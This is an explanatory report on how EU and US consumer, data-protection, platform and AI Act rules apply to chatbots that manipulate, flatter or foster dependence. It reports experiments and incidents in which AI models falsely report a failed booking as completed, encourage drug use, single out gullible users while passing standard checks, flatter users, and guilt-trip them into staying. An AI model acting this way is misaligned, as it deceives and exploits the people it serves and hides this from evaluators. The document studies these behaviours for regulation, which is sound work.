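# Standards and laws that protect users against manipulation by large language models

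## How a chatbot can steer its user, and what a protective rule must settle

A large language model is a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict what is likely to come next, and a chatbot lets people exchange messages with one. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini help people with work, shopping and health questions, and many users also tell them about private troubles. Companion chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI offer a continuing relationship. *The spread of AI companions and the challenges they generate* (Negreiro and Anaç, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, describes products designed for "personalised, emotionally engaging interactions".

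Both kinds of product adapt to the user and often remember earlier conversations, and their makers usually earn more when users come back, subscribe or buy something. Legislators and standards bodies have therefore begun to ask how to protect user autonomy, which is a person's ability to form beliefs and make decisions by their own reasoning, without hidden or irresistible steering. When Negreiro and Anaç wrote in May 2026, the EU had no law specifically for AI companions, though several general laws might apply to them.

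### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and dependence

Almost everything a chatbot writes influences somebody, so a rule against all influence would ban chatbots. Persuasion is influence through reasons and information that the person can see and weigh. A chatbot that compares two mortgages and recommends one is persuading, even if the user changes their mind completely. Deception means causing a person to hold a false belief.

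Manipulation is much harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts the main accounts into three groups. Some philosophers hold that manipulation bypasses reason, as subliminal advertising is popularly imagined to do. Taken literally, this account leaves out nagging and guilt trips, because their targets keep deliberating. If bypassing reason instead means any non-rational influence, the account would count graphic warnings about smoking as manipulation. Other philosophers treat manipulation as trickery that leads the target into a faulty belief or an unfitting emotion. This explains guilt trips, which induce excessive guilt, but not emotional blackmail, which doesn't require a trick. The third group treats manipulation as pressure, in which the manipulator attaches a penalty to refusal that is too mild to count as coercion. This covers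 emotional blackmail, but most defenders of the view offer it as an account of only some manipulation.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives the most influential definition of manipulation for software. It defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by targeting and exploiting their vulnerabilities as decision-makers. Influence is covert if the person doesn't notice it and couldn't easily notice it. An advertisement can be manipulative in this sense even if it is entirely true. The paper's example is a psychiatrist who advertises only to people he suspects are depressed, at the hours when they probably feel worst.

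The covertness condition fits guilt trips poorly, because the target usually knows what is going on. Susser and colleagues reply that such cases are mostly failed attempts at concealment, and that the manipulator succeeds only if the target stays unaware. This reply seems weak when the target sees the tactic and gives in anyway. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, accept covertness as a useful proxy but name guilt trips as a case where it misleads. There is also some evidence that making a tactic visible does little to weaken it. Nallur, Renaud and Gudkov (2024), in *Nudging Using Autonomous Agents*, cite a finding that a nudge (a small change in how a choice is presented, meant to influence what people choose) is no less effective when people can see it.

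A broader definition is more useful for judging rules. It defines manipulation as influence that works by bypassing or exploiting weaknesses in a person's reasoning, whether or not it uses falsehoods. The boundaries of this definition are unclear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a proposal by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein for a right against manipulation. Sunstein argues that an approximate definition is good enough for a law if it identifies the forms of manipulation that governments should regulate.

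Emotional dependence is a condition of the user, not a type of influence. A person is dependent when their reliance on a chatbot for support or company is hard for them to reduce and displaces other parts of their life. One user in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers and companion chatbots, described near-daily use "while giving up sleep, schoolwork, and contact with people". This was dependence more because of what the use displaced than because of how often it happened. A person could become dependent on a chatbot that never manipulated or deceived them, so a ban on manipulation does not automatically address dependence.

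### How influence gets into a language model

Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of human writing. The collection includes sales copy, love letters and family quarrels, so the resulting "base model" can produce a guilt trip about as easily as a recipe, though nothing in its training so far favours guilt trips over other text.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tunes a base model. The company first trains the model on examples of ideal answers. The model then writes many answers, which the company scores with "reward signals", and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some of those signals come from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the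 score.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this procedure increases sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In the idealised case, the tuned model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the base model's probability of giving that answer, $r$ is the score and $\beta$ is the strength of the tuning. Suppose a user states a false belief, the base model goes along with it 20% of the time, and agreeing answers score one point higher than corrections. With $\beta = 1$, agreement rises to about 40%. With $\beta = 2$ it reaches about 65%. A base model that never agreed would give the tuning nothing to multiply. So a modest lean among raters can become a strong habit in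 the model, and no rater needs to have asked for flattery.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) finds that human raters lean only modestly towards more agreeable answers. In three sets of ratings, the preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival more often than it was less agreeable, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the user was often right. But when users made unfounded moral or interpersonal claims, visitors to the open voting site Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while raters recruited across five countries for another dataset leaned slightly against it.

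Developers also use other models to grade answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write grading criteria for "social harmony", without mentioning sycophancy. The resulting rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained a small model on 20 such rubrics, and on 20 opposite ones. It wrongly agreed in 39.9% of tests with the first group and 36.9% with the second. The gap is modest, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce one.

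Memory had the largest effect in their tests. A one-paragraph profile of the user, placed just before the question, raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average across 14 models, while another person's profile had little effect. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The users were synthetic, so these figures measure how sensitive the models are, not how often real users meet the problem. In *Recalling Too Well* (2026), systems that extract notes from old conversations produced more sycophancy than giving the model the conversations themselves. But *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) found that memory profiles did not raise sycophancy in Llama 4 Scout and that context about the user did not raise it in GPT 5.1, so a developer can apparently personalise a model without making it more sycophantic.

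The last source of influence is what a company optimises its product for. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes work with the Chai companion platform to train a reward model that predicts how engaging a reply will be, using conversation length as one of the measures. If sounding hurt when users say "goodnight" keeps them typing, such a system will favour replies that sound hurt. OpenAI, by contrast, wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it does not measure success by time spent, though it does watch whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. Sometimes the aim of keeping users engaged is explicit. MediaPost's *Addiction Could Become Microsoft's Hidden Ad Metric* (2026) reports on a leaked Microsoft memo about making users "addicted" to the assistant Scout. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, publicly criticised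 the memo.

### Influence that nobody intended

A memo like that would be useful evidence in court, but harmful influence can arise without one. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small, safety-trained Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals from simulated users. The model learned to report that a booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed out of the user's sight. In therapy-style chats, it learned to encourage drug use or theft in users who wanted to hear that.

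The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users susceptible, by writing gullibility or overdependence into their background. The model learned to recognise those users and encourage them, while it behaved properly with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed nothing unusual. The cues were probably more obvious than those real people give. Still, the model learned to target these users when the researchers rewarded it only for approval.

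A milder case occurred in public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added thumbs-up data as a reward signal. Trial users liked it and the company's test results looked good, so managers released it although some expert testers felt it was slightly off. Three days later the company began to withdraw it. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, published the same month, attributed the behaviour to too much attention to short-term feedback. The experiment by Williams and colleagues makes this explanation believable, although OpenAI has an obvious interest in calling the behaviour an accident.

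If manipulation requires intention, as Susser and colleagues hold, then it is unclear who manipulated anyone here. One solution is to look for something like intention in the software. Under the test Franklin and colleagues use, a system intends an effect if one can understand it as planning how its behaviour serves some objective. Another solution is to drop the requirement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, the philosopher Michael Klenk counts influence as manipulative when the influencer does not care whether it shows the target any real reasons. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists ways to attribute intention to an AI system, through its designers or the purpose of the product, but also includes the option of asking only whether the harm was foreseeable, as in negligence law. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who turn to chatbots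 for mental health support, also argues for foreseeability. That test looks the most workable, and since April 2025 no large developer can plausibly claim that sycophancy was unforeseeable.

### Three test cases

Three invented cases, all close to documented conduct, make it possible to compare rules that use very different words.

In Case 1, an adult talks to a companion chatbot every evening, knowing that it is software. Each time they say goodnight, it replies that it will be hurt if they leave, and they stay up later than they meant to. They lose sleep, but no doctor has diagnosed an illness. It is unclear whether staff designed these replies or the model picked them up in training. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) quotes a real example from an audit of companion apps: "I exist solely for you, remember?"

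In Case 2, a merchant pays the operator of a general-purpose assistant to promote its goods. A user confides in the assistant about their anxiety, and the assistant uses what they said to sell them a costly health product. Everything it tells them about the product is true. A label may disclose the payment, but the user cannot see that what they confided shaped the pitch. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of risks, mentions a companion app whose chatbot exploited users' attachment to sell services.

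In case 3, a developer tunes an assistant on user approval, and the assistant praises one user's plans and judgement. Over several months, the user lets it make decisions about work, money and family. No single answer would alarm a reader, the user is satisfied, and nobody at the company wanted this to happen.

Each case has a variant in which the user is 15 and everything else stays the same.

### What kind of rule, and what it must settle

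A statute is a law passed by a legislature. It binds every company within its scope, and a breach can lead to fines, court orders or damages. A voluntary standard is a technical document from a body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Companies may ignore it, but it gains force indirectly when a contract requires it or a court treats it as a measure of reasonable care.

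A harmonised standard lies between the two and exists only in European law. The European Commission asks a European standards body to write it, then publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. After that, a product that complies with the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers, though an authority can rebut this presumption. Companies may choose not to use the standard, but they must then show in their own way that they meet the law.

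A rule has to specify which products it covers. A law on chatbots marketed as companions would cover Case 1 but might not cover the assistants in Cases 2 and 3, although people confide in those too. A law on any software that sustains a human-like relationship would cover more, perhaps even characters in video games. Age limits raise another problem, because a duty towards 15-year-olds does little if the company doesn't have to find out which users are 15.

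A protective rule also has to say what conduct it forbids or requires. Legislators can ban a specific technique, such as guilt appeals when a user tries to leave. Inspectors can test for that, and the ban would clearly cover Case 1, but it would not cover new techniques. Legislators can instead ban manipulation in general, but philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. A ban on hidden influence, for example, might well miss Case 1, where the user sees everything. Neither approach fits Case 3 well. A duty to test for sycophancy and dependence before release would fit it better.

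Many claims would probably fail for lack of proof. A rule may require intention, which Case 3 is defined to lack. It may require an effect, meaning proof that the user would otherwise have decided differently. Or it may require harm above some threshold, as the EU's ban on manipulative AI does. Losses that are trivial on their own can become serious when repeated, as late nights would over a year, and *Manipulation and the AI Act* also points out that small losses add up. Susser and colleagues would object to requiring harm at all, because they think the basic injury is to the person's process of deciding and occurs even when the outcome is good.

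Finally, the rule must settle who enforces it. This could be a regulator, a public prosecutor, or injured users if the statute gives them a private right of action (a right to sue under it). The choice affects what evidence comes to light, because a user sees only their own conversations. If a model treats 2% of people differently, as in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, an inspector posing as an ordinary customer will probably find nothing wrong. Only someone with the power to demand training records and conversation logs could discover the pattern.

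## Consumer, data protection and platform law before chatbots, 2005 to 2022

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, neither the European Union nor the US Congress had passed a law for chatbots. The EU and the US both had general laws against misleading or pressuring customers, and the EU also had laws on personal data and online platforms. Regulators and courts later used several of these laws against chatbot companies. How well each law applies to chatbots depends mostly on what it requires someone to prove.

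### Unfair selling in the European Union

The European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005), which the Commission now proposes to replace, bans unfair business practices towards consumers. Under its general clause, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and materially distorts, or is likely to materially distort, consumers' economic behaviour. Professional diligence is the skill and care that consumers can reasonably expect from an honest trader in that field. A practice materially distorts consumers' behaviour if it impairs their ability to make an informed decision enough that they take a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken.

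A transactional decision is a decision about whether, how and on what terms to buy, pay for, keep or give up a product, or to use a contractual right. This includes renewing a subscription to a companion app, but not leaving a job on a chatbot's advice. The European Commission's 2021 guidance on the Directive also treats continuing to use a service, for example by scrolling through a feed, as a transactional decision. Under that reading, the Directive would cover chatbots that keep people talking. But the guidance does not bind courts, and a judge might find that a user with a flat-rate subscription makes no economic choice by talking for another half hour.

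The benchmark is the average consumer, who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". Judges decide for themselves how such a person would typically react, without needing statistics. If a trader aims a practice at a particular group, such as children, judges consider the average member of that group instead. They do the same if a practice is likely to distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group that is especially vulnerable because of mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity, and the trader could reasonably have foreseen this.

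The two main kinds of unfair practice under the Directive are misleading and aggressive practices. A trader can mislead with true statements if the overall presentation deceives, and the deception may concern the trader's motives or the nature of the sales process as well as the product. Hiding a commercial purpose is also misleading. An aggressive practice uses harassment, coercion or undue influence to significantly impair the consumer's freedom of choice. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power over the consumer to apply pressure in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision. Courts must consider timing and persistence, obstacles to cancelling, and whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. Because a trader can break the rule on aggressive practices without lying or hiding anything, it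 comes closer to addressing manipulation than anything else in the Directive.

An authority can stop an unfair practice without proving that anyone lost money or chose differently, or that the trader acted intentionally or negligently. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a think tank analysis, it is enough that the practice is capable of influencing an average consumer's transactional decision. Since May 2022, consumers harmed by an unfair practice have also had a right to remedies such as compensation or ending the contract.

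### Deception and unfairness in American law

The American counterpart is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. Congress wrote the ban in general terms because any list of unfair practices would soon have been out of date. The working definitions come from court cases and the FTC's policy statements.

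The FTC (1983) considers a claim, omission or practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances and is material, which means likely to affect the consumer's choice of a product or conduct regarding it. The agency does not have to show that anyone was actually misled. A seller is not responsible for every foolish misreading, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But if the seller targets terminally ill people, the agency considers how an ordinary member of that group would respond.

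In the 1983 statement, the FTC also says that it judges a whole course of dealing, which suits a chatbot conversation that runs for months, and warns that a formal disclaimer may not cure an otherwise deceptive message. The FTC (2016) restated the test in a policy on advertisements that look like something else, but limited that policy to commercial speech. A chatbot's paid recommendation probably qualifies as commercial speech, but its affectionate small talk may not.

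A practice can be unfair without creating a false belief, so unfairness could in principle cover manipulation that uses only true statements. The FTC (1980) defined an unfair practice as one that causes consumers substantial injury that they could not reasonably have avoided and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. In 1994 Congress put this test into the statute, in section 45(n) of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* (2018), and barred the agency from basing a finding mainly on public policy. That restriction followed the agency's conduct in the 1970s, when, by its own account (FTC, 2003), it misused its unfairness power to legislate against practices it considered contrary to public policy, which alarmed Congress. In the 1990s the agency almost entirely avoided using the power.

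The injury condition is the main difficulty. Lost money and risks to health count, and so can a small harm to a large number of people. Emotional harm ordinarily does not. The FTC's 1980 statement allows for extreme cases with a clearly demonstrable tangible injury, comparable to harassing late-night calls from debt collectors. It also cites a case against the Arthur Murray dance studios, whose sales teams pressured customers emotionally and refused to let them leave the room until they signed a contract. Undue influence over highly susceptible buyers can also be unfair, such as promoting fraudulent cures to cancer patients. But the agency found undue influence in advertising hard to define, and said it would act only against "substantial coercive-like practices" that cause significant injury.

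Users cannot sue under section 5, though many states have similar laws that let them sue. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of the general ban. Civil penalties are mostly for violating an order or a more specific rule, so a company that invents a new way to pressure people will often get an order before it risks a fine.

### Fair use of what a person has confided

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. It covers the processing of personal data, including what an identifiable user tells a chatbot, whether or not the user buys anything. Article 5 requires this processing to be fair. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, interprets this as ruling out processing that is unjustifiably detrimental, unlawfully discriminatory, unexpected or misleading to the person concerned.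 Article 25 requires data protection by design, so companies must build fairness into their systems from the start. The Board says this includes recognising imbalances of power and giving people as much autonomy over their data as possible.

The Irish regulator applied the fairness principle to TikTok in 2023, after a binding decision by the Board. The regulator found that TikTok had used deceptive design to nudge children towards settings that made their content public by default. TikTok has challenged the findings in the EU's Court of Justice.

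A breach of data protection law is easier to prove than a breach of consumer law. Nobody has to show that the company's conduct changed a decision or caused serious harm, and the company must be able to demonstrate that it complies. Health data has extra protection, and a company normally needs the person's explicit consent to use it. The Future of Privacy Forum stresses that these rules can apply even to conduct that does not meet the high thresholds of the EU's later ban on manipulative AI.

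But fairness under the GDPR concerns what a company does with data. If a companion chatbot gives every user the same guilt-inducing reply to "goodnight", the harm comes from the reply, and the company may have used no information about the user beyond that word. The Board objects to dark patterns because they push people into decisions that weaken the protection of their data. That reply does not do so, although the Board's broader language about respecting autonomy and not exploiting vulnerabilities might cover it.

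### Undisclosed bots in California

California passed the first statute on undisclosed bots in 2018, and it took effect in July 2019. It bans using a bot to communicate online with a person in California with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity. The ban applies only when the aim is to deceive the person about the content of the communication in order to encourage a purchase or sale or influence a vote. Anyone enforcing the law has to prove both the intent to mislead and one of those two purposes. A clear and conspicuous disclosure that the account is a bot removes liability.

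This law does not cover a bot that poses as a human friend only to keep someone company. It also does not cover the three test cases, because their users know that they are talking to software. The statute is based on the idea that people can look after themselves once they know they are dealing with a bot, but many users of companion chatbots already know this.

### Manipulative interfaces on online platforms

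Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act has the most promising wording. The final text (Council of the EU, 2022) prohibits online platforms from designing, organising or operating their interfaces in a way that "deceives or manipulates" users, or that otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The decisions need not be purchases. The preamble says dark patterns can do this "either on purpose or in effect", so a practice can be a dark pattern even if the platform did not intend it.

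Unfortunately, Article 25 applies only to online platforms, so chatbot users lose most of the protection its wording would otherwise give them. An online platform is a service that stores information and disseminates it to the public at a user's request, and "the public" means a potentially unlimited number of people. A chatbot's private reply goes to only one person. An app where users publish characters for others to talk to might be a platform in that respect, but Article 25 wouldn't necessarily cover the private conversations.

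The ban in Article 25 also excludes practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or the GDPR covers. The directive covers most of what a company does to sell or supply a service to consumers, and the GDPR covers most of what it does with their data. The ban therefore covers few practices, even on a platform.

On 31 August 2026, the Commission brought ChatGPT under the Act's strictest tier, making it the first AI chatbot to fall under the Act (Schumacher, 2026, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*). However, the Commission designated it as a very large online search engine, and Article 25 binds only platforms. ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU. From January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce the function's systemic risks, including harm to minors and to mental well-being, and submit to independent audits. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026),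 in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue that the assessment might have to include the chat function as a "related system", but this is not yet settled.

### An average consumer and an audience of one

The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the average consumer's perspective may not help when an AI system sends highly personalised messages designed to manipulate an individual. A judge can reasonably imagine the typical reader of a poster shown to a million people, but a chatbot writes each message for one person, sometimes with detailed information about what worries them.

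Courts could narrow the group, for example to people with an anxiety disorder. But the Directive's rule on vulnerable consumers requires a clearly identifiable group that is vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, which does not describe someone who is briefly lonely. A model may also single out susceptible users by itself, as one did in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. The company could then argue that it did not target these users and did not foresee the result, though the second argument is weaker now that the experiment is public.

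The Directive's rule on exploiting a misfortune fits a single person better because it concerns one consumer's circumstances, but it requires the trader to be aware of them. If a user tells a chatbot about their divorce and no employee reads the conversation, a court would have to decide whether the company is aware of it. The 2005 text does not settle this. The court should probably treat the company as aware of whatever its software stores and uses, since companies could otherwise use automation as a defence.

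Rules on dark patterns have a different problem, because they were developed for designs that an inspector can capture in a screenshot. Article 25 singles out three practices for possible guidance: making one option more prominent, asking again after the user has chosen, and making it harder to cancel than to subscribe. An "online interface" includes any software, so a court could treat a model's replies as part of one. But the replies vary between users, and even when the same user tries twice, so a screenshot is weak evidence of the company's general practice.

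### The three test cases under the older laws

In Case 1, the companion chatbot's nightly guilt trips are plausibly an aggressive practice under the European Union's Directive, because they persistently pressure the user just as they try to leave. An authority would have to show that the company was exploiting a position of power, perhaps through the user's attachment, and that staying online is a transactional decision. The second would be easy to show if the chatbot pleaded in the same way against cancelling a paid subscription. The authority would not need to find out whether staff designed the guilt trips.

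American law is less promising for this user. They know they are talking to a program, so a claim of deception looks weak. Lost sleep might count as a health injury in an unfairness claim, especially if it affects many users, but the company would answer that anybody can close an app. The dance studio's customers, by contrast, could not leave the room. The FTC would need evidence that the replies are a real obstacle to leaving, and one user's lost sleep would probably not be enough.

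The older laws provide many more grounds for action in Case 2, where a paid promotion is aimed at an anxious user. The user's disclosures about their anxiety are probably health data, so using them to sell the user something without explicit consent would breach the GDPR, whether or not the user bought it. Under the Directive, a sales pitch can be unlawful even if its claims are true. Even if a label discloses the payment, an authority could find a misleading omission because the user wasn't told how the assistant used their anxiety. It could also allege an aggressive practice if the anxiety was serious enough to impair the user's judgement.

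The FTC could likewise treat the missing information as deceptive. Unfairness would be harder to prove if the product works as described, because the agency would have to weigh that benefit against the harm. The Digital Services Act bans advertisements based on profiling with health data, which matches Case 2 almost exactly, but again the rule applies only to online platforms.

These laws do not cover most of Case 3. The user's decisions about work and family are not transactional, and no single flattering answer distorts a purchase. An authority might argue that the flattery keeps the user paying for the assistant, and that professional diligence has included testing for sycophancy since the GPT-4o episode of April 2025. It would still have to show that the flattery impairs an informed choice about the subscription, which is difficult when the customer is satisfied. The FTC could act if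 the company had advertised objective advice, or perhaps if many users had lost money by following bad advice. The GDPR becomes relevant if a stored profile of the user contributes to the flattery, as it did in the tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, but whether that makes the processing unfair is an open question.

When the user is 15, the benchmark can shift to an average or reasonable teenager if the company targets teenagers or, under the Directive, could foresee the effect on them. The Directive also treats a direct exhortation to children to buy something as unfair in all circumstances, which would strengthen Case 2. The decisions about school or family in Case 3 are still not transactional when the user is 15. These consumer laws also impose no general duty to find out which users are 15, and the Council of the EU's text of the Digital Services Act expressly exempts platforms from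 having to process extra personal data to do so.

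## How the EU wrote its ban on manipulative AI systems, 2021 to 2024

EU consumer law protects the decisions people make as customers, but not most of the decisions they discuss with a chatbot. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, which included a ban on manipulation that would apply to any kind of decision. The Commission drafts EU laws, and the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, amend and adopt them. That process took three years for the AI Act, and ChatGPT was released about halfway through.

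### The Commission's draft

Article 5 of the draft prohibited four practices, two of which concerned manipulation. Point (a) banned AI systems that use "subliminal techniques", which work without the person being conscious of them, to materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause physical or psychological harm to that person or someone else. Point (b) banned systems that exploit a specific group's vulnerabilities due to age or disability to distort behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause the same kinds of harm. Both points applied to selling such a system as well as using it.

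The drafters do not seem to have had chatbots in mind. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) reports two examples that the Commission gave in its briefings: an inaudible sound in lorry cabs that makes drivers work longer than is safe, and a doll with a voice assistant that lures a child into dangerous behaviour by presenting it as a game. Margrethe Vestager, then a vice-president of the Commission, also used a talking toy as her example, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU to ban unacceptable ‘subliminal’ AI systems* (2021). Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought the Commission's examples bordered on the fantastical, though the doll, at least, is now easy to imagine.

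### What the critics said

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius objected mainly that the draft permitted manipulation that was unlikely to harm an individual. Harm can build up over months without any single event serious enough to cross a legal threshold. They pointed out that the law on intimate partner violence increasingly looks at patterns of control instead of separate incidents, and that the draft already looked dated by comparison. They suggested instead a test based on what a reasonable person would accept. Canadian privacy law applies such a test to companies' purposes for using personal information.

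They also objected to the words "in order to", which made the ban depend on intention. Few sellers would admit to wanting to distort behaviour, and a seller could market a general-purpose system that a customer then configured to manipulate people. They doubted that the ban added much to the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. Unlike the directive, the ban covered decisions unrelated to buying, but the harm condition removed most of that gain.

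Cohen (2023) argued that "subliminal techniques" was a highly ambiguous category, and that treating vulnerability as a trait of groups overlooked how AI can find and exploit the weaknesses of one individual.

In *EU's AI Act Resurrects Subliminal Messaging Panic*, Grady (2022) attacked the draft from the opposite side, arguing that it rested on unfounded fears of mind control, that other laws already protected people, and that the ban would hold back legitimate uses of AI. He and the critics who wanted a stronger ban agreed that existing law already provided much of this protection. This is fair for paid promotion such as Case 2, but wrong for Case 3, where an assistant flatters a user into handing over decisions about work and family, because the older laws barely cover those decisions.

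### How the Council and Parliament changed the text

The Council of the EU made the first changes in a compromise draft of November 2021, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). The draft extended point (b) to people who are vulnerable because of their social or economic situation, and its preamble replaced intention with "the objective to or the effect of" distorting behaviour. Under the draft, selling or using a general-purpose AI system should not trigger any of the Act's requirements, which could have left assistants like ChatGPT outside the ban. The position the Council agreed a year later applied Article 5 to general-purpose systems too (Council of the EU, 2022).

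The European Parliament (2023) made the largest changes to the ban in June 2023. It added techniques that are manipulative or deceptive without being subliminal, raised the level of harm required for the ban to apply, and described what it means to distort a decision. Parliament and the Council then negotiated a common text, which Parliament approved in March 2024. According to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the vote was 523 to 46, with 49 abstentions. The table's final column follows the official wording as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks.

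| Element | Commission, 2021 | Council of the EU, 2022 | European Parliament, 2023 | Adopted Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technique, point (a) | Subliminal | Subliminal | Subliminal, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" | As Parliament |
| Link to behaviour, both points | "In order to" distort it | Objective or effect | Objective or effect | Objective or effect |
| Effect on the decision, point (a) | Not specified | Not specified | Less able to make an informed decision, so decides differently | As Parliament |
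| Harm, both points | Physical or psychological | Physical or psychological | Significant | Significant |
| Who suffers the harm, point (a) | A person | A person | A person or a group | A person or a group |
| Who is vulnerable, point (b) | A specific group | A specific group | A person or a specific group | A person or a specific group |
| Source of vulnerability, point (b) | Age or disability | Age, disability, social or economic situation | Also known or predicted personality traits | Age, disability, social or economic situation |

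Parliament took its description of a distorted decision almost word for word from the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive but left out the word "transactional", so quitting a job on a chatbot's advice can count. The Act also requires stronger proof of distortion. The directive requires only that a practice be likely to distort decisions, whereas in the Act "likely" applies only to the harm. An authority that cannot prove that a system's objective was to distort behaviour must therefore show that it actually did so.

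The change to the harm condition widened the ban in one respect and narrowed it in another. Financial losses now count, which matters for a user who buys a costly health product. But the adopted Act requires significant harm, whereas the Commission's draft covered any physical or psychological harm. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had wanted the opposite of this second change.

Point (b) partly meets Cohen's objection about individuals. It now protects a single person, but only if the vulnerability comes from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Parliament's reference to "personality traits" would have gone further, and would probably have covered the gullible and overdependent users whom a model learned to target in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* objected that Parliament's amendments mentioned personality traits six times without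 defining them. The negotiators dropped the phrase, which removed the problem of definition but may leave an adult who is merely lonely or trusting without protection under point (b).

Article 5 has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The EU amended the Act in July 2026. The summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) mentions new prohibitions on systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material, but no change to the ban on manipulation.

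### Recital 29

EU laws open with numbered recitals that explain their aims. Recitals create no duties by themselves, but courts use them to interpret the articles. Recital 29 explains the ban on manipulation and includes some of the critics' points that were left out of Article 5.

The European Commission's *Recital 29* page contains the most useful passage for chatbot users. It shows that the ban is meant to cover both techniques people don't notice and techniques they notice but "are not able to control or resist". Susser and colleagues, who define manipulation as covert, would not count the second kind as manipulation. Case 1 would have to fall under the second kind, because the user can see every guilt trip. The idea dates from the Council's 2022 text, where it was an odd fit for a ban on subliminal techniques. That text's examples were virtual reality and brain-machine interfaces, so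 a court might hesitate to apply the idea to a chatbot that pleads with someone to stay.

The recital describes significant harm as "sufficiently important adverse impacts" on physical or psychological health or on financial interests. It includes harms that accumulate over time, so small injuries over several months could together qualify. An authority could add up a year of lost sleep, for example, but would still have to show that the total harm is significant.

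Other passages narrow the ban. Schoenherr's *AI Act draft status 21 January 2024* (2024), a law firm's copy of the negotiated text, contains the whole recital under its earlier number, 16. Common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, do not in themselves count as manipulation, and lawful medical treatment is outside the ban. That should partly reassure critics like Grady. The recital also gives examples of people whose social or economic situation makes them vulnerable, but these are people in extreme poverty and members of ethnic or religious minorities, whose situations are very different from that of someone going through a divorce.

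The same document lists personal autonomy among seven ethical principles that the negotiators describe as non-binding. The European Parliament had wanted an article requiring every company covered by the Act to make its "best efforts" to follow such principles, including respect for personal autonomy. Even that article would have imposed only a soft duty, but without it, a user whose autonomy has suffered has to rely on the conditions in Article 5.

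### "Purposefully" and "effect"

Point (a) awkwardly requires the technique to be "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive, yet it is enough for the system to have the effect of distorting behaviour. The Council had introduced "effect" when the ban covered only subliminal techniques. Parliament kept the word and put "purposefully" before the techniques it added.

One way to reconcile the two words is to require that a company chose the technique on purpose, but not that it wanted to change anyone's decisions. The ban could then apply if a companion app's staff wrote guilt-inducing goodbyes because they found them charming, and users then struggled to leave, but not if the model picked up the same goodbyes in training. This reading gives each word a separate role, but it favours companies that don't look closely at what their models have learned.

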